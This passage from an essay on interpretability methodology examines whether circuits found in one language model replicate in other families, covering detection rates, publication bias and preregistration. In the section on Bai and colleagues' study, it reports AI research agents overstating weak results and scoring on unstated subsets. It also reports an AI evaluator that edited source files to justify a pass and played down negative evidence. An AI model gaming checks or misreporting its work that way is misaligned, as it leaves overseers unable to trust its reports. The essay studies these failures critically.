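The most successful attempt had the most lenient definition. Saanum and colleagues accepted any number of heads, anywhere in the model, as long as a probe could read the chunk type from them. Bhardia and colleagues required one or two heads that stood out from all the others. If they had accepted any group of heads that carries the comparison, Llama might have passed. If Saanum and colleagues had required one dominant context-matching head, some of their targets might have failed. The four studies therefore can't show that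 in-context patterns are more universal than number comparison.

### What a failed search can mean

When researchers can't find a circuit in the target model, the mechanism may be absent, spread over many parts, or present in a form that their method can't detect. Bhardia and colleagues concede that Llama and Gemma might have a highly distributed circuit for comparing numbers, but maintain that their result still counts against universality. It does count against the claim that a few dominant heads recur, but not against the claim that the models compare numbers in the same way, because a distributed circuit could carry out the same procedure.

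How much a failure counts depends on how likely the method was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism is absent, and let $d$ be the probability that the method finds it if it is present. If the method never reports a mechanism that isn't there, then after a failed search

$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

If a mechanism has a 50% chance of being present in the target model and the method finds 90% of the mechanisms that exist, a failed search raises the probability that the mechanism is absent from 50% to 91%. If the method finds only 30%, the probability rises to 59%. None of the four studies estimated this detection rate for its target models.

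Researchers can estimate $d$ with a positive control, which means applying the same method to mechanisms the target model is known to have. Induction heads are an obvious choice, because earlier studies found them in models of many sizes. If patching can't find Llama's induction heads, its failure to find heads for comparing numbers is uninformative. Neither Bhardia and colleagues nor Dotsinski and colleagues ran such a control in Llama. Dotsinski and colleagues' success in GPT-2 and Pythia shows that their code works, but not that the logit lens works in Llama.

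Venkatesh's induction test could have served as a control, and its result for Pythia-160M shows why a control is useful. Venkatesh reports no functional induction heads in that model, but earlier work on IOI had identified three, and Venkatesh's own attention scores show a dominant one in layer 8. The model predicted the test sequences worse than chance, so ablation could do little to reduce its performance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes such floor effects as a general weakness of ablation studies, along with interventions that remove the wrong quantity because they are applied at the wrong point in the model.

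The method should also work in the source model. Xu looked for the IOI roles in three models with a billion active parameters each and found that a different role mattered most in each. But on Xu's prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, against 99.3% in the original IOI study. Xu therefore couldn't check the method on the model where the roles were first found. The gap between the two results also needs an explanation.

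Testing heads one at a time can make a redundant mechanism look absent. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that ablating only the name mover heads raised accuracy on IOI by 7 points, while ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and reversed the model's preference, changing the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 in Pythia 6.9B favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the known fact when it is a language, and that its average effect over the whole dataset is almost zero. A search of Llama that averages over mixed subjects could also miss such heads.

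A second method has given a different result for how Llama chooses between fact and context. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow or ignore a false statement on request. They then searched the residual stream for a single direction that controls this choice and found one at layer 16. When they removed the instruction and set the value along this direction by hand, the model answered correctly in both modes on 83% of examples, compared with 95% with the instruction.

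The logit lens is unlikely to reveal such a direction, since the direction encodes which source to use and not a particular answer. This makes it more likely that Dotsinski and colleagues' method missed something, but it isn't conclusive because they used the base model and didn't tell it which source to trust. In the base model, setting the direction worked well when the prompt included ten examples but failed completely without them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, so the control direction may be more universal than the heads.

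Researchers can also find the signal a circuit is supposed to carry, change it, and see whether the answer changes. This test works however many heads write the signal. Bhardia and colleagues did the first part, using principal components to locate the point at which "Yes" and "No" prompts separate in Llama and Gemma. But principal components show only that a signal is present, not that the model uses it. They can also miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation, so although there seems to be no signal before the leading Qwen heads, this is weak evidence that none exists.

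In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) ran a causal test on the same Llama model. They asked the model which of two people was born first and shifted the residual stream at the second person's name along a direction that predicts birth years. This reversed the model's answer more often than shifts in random directions did, but only in about the first half of the layers. Results were broadly similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The task requires the model to recall the birth years before comparing them, and the direction represents a birth year, not the outcome of the comparison. Even so, Llama and Qwen look more alike in this test than in the scores of individual heads.

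Together, these checks can narrow down the reason for a failure:

| Result in the target model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The method also misses a mechanism that the target is known to have | The method doesn't work well in this model |
| Changing the signal changes the answer, but only large groups of heads have much effect | The mechanism is spread over many parts |
| A second method finds a few components with the expected effects | The first method missed the mechanism |
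| The positive control succeeds, but no method finds the signal or its expected effects | The mechanism is probably absent |

Saanum and colleagues came closest to this standard by combining probes with group ablations and random controls in every target model, but they had no failure to explain. The studies that reported failures in Llama and Gemma did not reach the last row of the table, so neither is good evidence that those models lack the source model's mechanism.

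## Selective reporting of successful transfers, and rules against it

Readers know about the problems with two circuits in Llama because the teams that looked for the circuits reported those problems, but researchers don't have to do this. A researcher who looks for a circuit in five models and finds it in one can write a paper about only that model without saying anything false.

### How the record becomes skewed

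The simplest way to report transfers selectively is to leave out some of the models tried. If the first patching run on a target model shows nothing, or the code for it is awkward, the researcher may drop the model and never mention it.

Researchers can also drop prompts. Some filtering is necessary, because a circuit for a task can't explain prompts on which the model fails the task, and Dotsinski and colleagues filtered separately for each model for this reason. Filtering becomes a problem when it depends on how the circuit performs. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer on 60 of 100 prompts, and the researcher then decides that half of the 40 failures were badly worded and removes them. The success rate rises from 60% to 75%.

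Researchers can also loosen the matching standard after seeing the results. If the target model lacks the right heads at the right depth, it may have heads with similar roles elsewhere, and if it lacks those too, it may still carry out the same three steps. A researcher who keeps loosening the standard will eventually reach a description that fits any model that can do the task. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis prevents this, because nobody can then replace a failed claim with a weaker one without anyone noticing.

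Researchers have even more freedom in how they test a circuit. Miller and colleagues listed six choices, and with only two options for each, there are 64 ways to test one circuit's faithfulness. The scores can differ widely. A researcher can get a misleading result without trying all 64, by adjusting the test until the score looks right.

Finally, whole studies can be missing from the published literature. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and that many checks end up in chat servers, social media threads and forum comments. In one of their examples, a researcher retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction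 of the original logit difference, and the researcher reported this in a comment under a blog post.

### The arithmetic of several targets

Suppose that the circuit is absent from every target, but the test is loose enough for a spurious match to pass in each one with probability 0.2. With five independent targets,

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

$$P(\text{at least four pass}) = 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.0067$$

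So a spurious circuit passes 67% of the time if one success in five targets is enough, but only 0.7% of the time if four are required. The four-of-five rule works only if the researcher reports every target tested. If the researcher tests ten models and reports only the best five, the chance that at least four pass is about 12%.

A strict rule also rejects genuine circuits. If all five targets have the circuit and the method finds it 90% of the time, at least four pass in 92% of cases. If the method finds it 70% of the time, that falls to 53%. A researcher should therefore estimate the method's detection rate before deciding how many targets must pass.

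The targets aren't independent, although these figures assume they are. Models in one family share an architecture and usually much of their training data. Separately developed families also learn from overlapping web text, and nearly all are transformers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the field rarely separates findings about one kind of model from findings about models in general, because it studies little besides transformers. The researcher also uses the same code on every target, so a bug or a badly chosen prompt template affects all of them.

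The table shows how much this matters. In each row, a spurious match still passes in any single target 20% of the time.

| Targets | At least one passes | At least four of five pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | 67% | 0.7% |
| Three models from one family that always agree, and two independent ones | 49% | 7% |
| Five families with a shared weakness | 42% | 11% |

In the last row, a quarter of tasks have a feature that makes a spurious match easy in every target, such as a template that general-purpose heads respond to in any model trained on web text. Each target passes with probability 0.65 on those tasks and 0.05 on the rest. The four-of-five rule then gives a false positive about 16 times as often as it does with independent targets. Adding more families of the same kind won't fix this, but adding a second template or a target with a different architecture might.

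### What evidence exists

No one appears to have published a count of failed attempts to transfer circuits between model families, so we don't know how skewed the published record is toward successes.

The closest evidence comes from Rai and colleagues' study of prompt variants, which stays within single models. Circuits failed to transfer in either direction for seven of its 136 pairs, but the circuits in those seven pairs still had a Jaccard overlap of 0.30 to 0.48, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of that size. A researcher who measured only overlap could have presented all seven as partial successes.

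Researchers do sometimes publish unfavourable results, such as the failures in Llama and Gemma. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 to try to reproduce Anthropic's work on interpretable features. They reproduced the basic extraction and steering but urged major caution.

The evidence about what happens inside individual studies is better. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent built on Claude Code to evaluate 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code as well as reading the report. The evaluator worked through a checklist three times for each piece. Twenty of the pieces were produced by an AI agent, half by replicating established papers and half by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by people.

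More than 90% of the pieces failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. A piece failed a check if it failed in any of the three runs, and the checks included missing software packages and needlessly repeated code. Several of the individual cases are more informative:

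- On a replication of the IOI study, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it leaned slightly towards the wrong name. The agent may simply have remembered the published answer, a risk that Haklay and colleagues also found.
- In a study of how models recognise unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.
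- In a study of acronyms, the agent scored its circuit on the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the shortcut had made the circuit look worse.
- In a study of multilingual prompts, the agent credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 that came from a single translation task and not from the average over the whole task.

The human judges also criticised one agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without giving a reason. The code showed that it had switched only because the first model failed to load. Someone who reads only the report can't tell an accident like this from a decision to drop an inconvenient model.

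The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified and another 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when it had no access to the code or did not run it. But in early runs it was sometimes selective itself, editing the source files to justify a pass or playing down negative evidence. When asked whether a finding carried over to a new model, it also sometimes checked only that the early layers did a similar job, which the experts thought was too weak a test.

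Other sciences have measured publication bias directly. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Many null results were therefore lost before a journal could reject them. The paper cites replication rates of about 36% for 100 psychology studies and 11 out of 53 for landmark preclinical cancer studies, although small samples and other problems also contribute to such low rates.

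Suppose that half of all attempts to transfer a circuit succeed, and that researchers publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, a 40-point gap. Then 75% of published attempts would be successes. This is only an analogy, though. Patching an open model costs far less than running a clinical experiment, so interpretability researchers can check each other's work more easily, but they may also abandon failed attempts more casually.

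### Fixing the test beforehand

The most direct remedy is to write down the targets, prompts, filters, matching standard, ablation method and thresholds before looking at any target. This takes little work for a small study. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes a replication of an IOI analysis in GPT-2 small. The researchers recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if a file does) of the plan, the prompts and the code before running the model on any new prompts. They used 24 prompts from eight templates and tested 12 pairs of heads from the published circuit alongside 12 control pairs.

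The plan should also say how many targets must pass. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chat models behave when users push back, set such a rule for deciding whether differences between vendors replicate. At least four of six measures had to sort the models by vendor, and at least three of four vendor profiles had to pass. A measure counted as untestable in any set of conversations where it almost never applied. A circuit study needs a similar category for targets that can't do the task, with the cut-off fixed in advance. Otherwise, a researcher could see a target fail and then call it untestable.

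The most ambitious example so far is *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026), which looked for the layers that write plus and minus signs in models from five families. When language models calculate a determinant or an integral, they sometimes get one sign wrong and everything else right. For each model, the researchers committed to particular layers, up to six predictions and numerical pass marks before testing new cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, and they reported every miss.

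For Gemma, Agarwal and colleagues had committed to layers 55 and 58, but the strongest late layers in the new cases were 58 and 60. They scored the original layers anyway and recorded four near-misses. That was the honest choice, but anyone who saw only the scorecard would think the mechanism was weaker in Gemma than it is.

The total of 23 also says less about replication than it seems to, because each model had its own pass marks. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the network would settle on the wrong sign late in at least a given share of cases. The marks for four of the five models were:

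| Model | Cases that must peak late (determinants) | Result | Verdict on determinants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 40% | 52.1% | Pass |
| Gemma | 50% | 42.9% | Near-miss |
| Llama | 60% | 79.2% | Pass |
| Phi | 80% | 94.7% | Pass |

Gemma would have passed with Mistral's pass mark, and Mistral would have failed with Llama's. The definition of "late" used for Gemma was also stricter, starting about 90% of the way through the network instead of about 77%. On integrals, Mistral and Phi narrowly missed their pass marks for this prediction. Mistral's overall verdict became a near-miss, while Phi's stayed a pass because the plan for Phi pooled the two tasks.

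Three of the six predictions for Phi correctly said that interventions would do almost nothing. These predictions are impressive, but they count as passes because Phi differed from the other models. One of Llama's passes came from a test that Agarwal and colleagues added later and labelled exploratory. They disclose all of this, and their aim was to show that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. But a replication should use the same pass marks for every target unless there is a stated reason to vary them, and should count predicted failures separately.

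According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the amount of testing needed to settle whether a circuit meets a threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance between the circuit's true score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.82 needs about 25 times as much testing as one with 0.90. A plan should therefore include a testing budget and allow "undecided" as a result.

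### Reporting everything that was tried

Choosing the test in advance doesn't help if researchers then leave some target models out of the report. The obvious rule is to report every model tried, but researchers need to agree on what counts as trying. A reasonable definition is that a model counts once the researcher has seen any result from it. That includes a model that showed no effect in the first patching run, but not one that never loaded. The main drawbacks are a longer appendix and a less tidy story.

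Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* reports tests of 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against thresholds fixed in advance, and 13 failed. If the paper had described only the other two, readers would not have known how many other candidates had been tested.

Researchers can change a registered plan as long as they disclose the changes. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the state space model Mamba-2, the researchers registered their main interventions, then added a comparison with Pythia as a dated amendment before running it. They labelled later analyses as post hoc. One finding about line breaks did not replicate on a second dataset, and they reported it as specific to the first.

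Releasing failed runs takes more effort, because someone has to tidy and document code for experiments that failed. Researchers often don't do this even for successful work. Bai and colleagues found that one human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments in its paper. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post negative and partial results and get credit for them, though they acknowledge that it doesn't yet have the active users it needs. Checking released work is becoming faster. Bai and colleagues' evaluator took under half an hour for most agent-written pieces and about an hour for human-written ones, while human experts took 2.2 hours on average.

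The chance baseline is the most demanding of these rules when done properly, because it has to include every choice the researchers made. If they tried three matching standards and kept the best score, they should do the same for each random circuit. If they searched all the target's heads for the closest match, the baseline should include the same search. When each random head independently has a 1% chance of passing a role test, at least one head in a 144-head model will pass 76% of the time.

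Stating assumptions takes only a few paragraphs, but few researchers do it systematically. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section devoted to the assumptions behind causal claims in any of ten interpretability papers, and two people who audited 30 papers got the same result. Lin and Liu want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

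### The Mechanistic Validity criterion

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, proposes criteria for cross-family replication. Its website lists no author or institution, so the criteria have no authority beyond the arguments for them. Its taxonomy was last updated on 16 May 2026.

Mechanistic Validity's Criterion E6 (Cross-Architecture Generalization) requires researchers to find the mechanism in at least one other model family, state how they matched the components, and compare the result with chance. Testing several sizes of GPT-2 doesn't qualify. These are good requirements, and many published attempts would not meet them.

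The criterion accepts any of three ways of matching components:

- a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions in which the heads write
- the accuracy of a classifier that identifies components across models from their weights
- the transfer of interchange intervention accuracy on the same task

Only the first includes a number, and that number is hard to interpret. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, but each model encodes information in its own way, and the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B have different widths. Researchers would first need to map one model's directions to the other's, and the criterion doesn't specify how. A flexible map fitted to a few heads could make unrelated heads look similar. The suggested null expectation, the cosine between random heads from different models, is informative only if the random heads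 go through the same map and the same search for a best match.

Allowing any one of the three criteria invites researchers to pick one after seeing the results. They must state which criterion they used, but they don't have to choose it in advance or report the others. If a spurious match passes each criterion with probability 0.2, independently, it passes at least one of them 49% of the time. A spurious circuit would then pass the four-of-five rule 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% if only a single criterion were allowed. E6 requires a match in only one family, so a researcher who tried five families and three criteria would find at least one match 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the criteria probably tend to agree, but E6 has no rule that limits the search.

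This seems inconsistent with the rest of the project. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* tell researchers to report disagreement between methods as a main result rather than discard one of the methods. In the project's work, a weight classifier and attribution patching picked out almost entirely different components. Applying this principle to E6 would mean choosing one criterion beforehand and reporting all three, which would solve most of the problem. The project is also cautious about its comparisons with Gemma-2B and Qwen-0.5B, rating the result only as "proposed" because the causal tests aren't yet complete.

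Its guidance on comparing different sizes of one model has a similar weakness. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* treats an overlap above 70% as a sign of the same algorithm, 40% to 70% as a sign of a shared core, and below 30% as a sign that the circuit is specific to one size. Scores between 30% and 40% are left unclassified. The guidance aligns heads by role and relative depth. If researchers matched heads by layer alone, even a random circuit of the same size would overlap with the IOI circuit by about 64%, which would count as a shared core. A strict test of roles would lower that figure, but the bands are the same however strict the test is.

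### The case against strict rules

Researchers learned much of what they know about circuits from work they could not have planned, such as the surprising discovery of backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Punishing researchers for departing from their plans might lead to fewer findings like this.

Lan and colleagues discuss several objections to standards, including that they would discourage new methods, that it is too early for them, and that techniques change too fast. They reply that the rules can be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as activation patching have lasted. This reply seems right for reporting rules but less convincing for numerical thresholds, which may have no theoretical basis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concedes this about its own evaluation framework. If everyone adopted the same bad threshold, it could do more harm than having several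 disputed ones.

But fixed thresholds can help exploration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits them with three of its most useful results, because clear failures led the researchers to look for other explanations of results they might otherwise have argued away.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the sample size beforehand, so it can mislead if they stop when the result looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes "anytime-valid" intervals for causal tests of circuits, which remain valid while researchers collect more data and refine their hypotheses. These intervals would make it safer to keep testing a promising circuit, but they can't correct for results on a target model that researchers leave out of their report.

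How much freedom a researcher can safely have in the search also depends on the claim. One example is enough to show that *some* small circuit in the target can do the task, however the researcher found it, as long as it works on fresh prompts. A claim that the target has the *source model's* circuit also requires a match between the two circuits, which a long search can produce by chance.

Exploratory work needs few rules, but a result presented as a replication needs a fresh test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) shows why. In a pilot on how models respond to pushback, one model abandoned its correct answer in 5 of 24 conversations with one style of pushback and in none of 72 with the other three. The difference was significant at p < 0.001, and the wording of the pushback suggested a plausible cause. In a later test with about four times as many questions,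 the model abandoned its answer in only 9 of 636 conversations, spread over three of the four styles.

Researchers can easily write new prompts for a test, but they have few model families to test on. A researcher who has adjusted a method until it works in Llama can't use Llama as an independent test. It makes sense to explore in the source model and one or two targets, and to run nothing on the other families until the plan is fixed. Newly released families are especially useful for the final test because nobody can have tuned the method to them.
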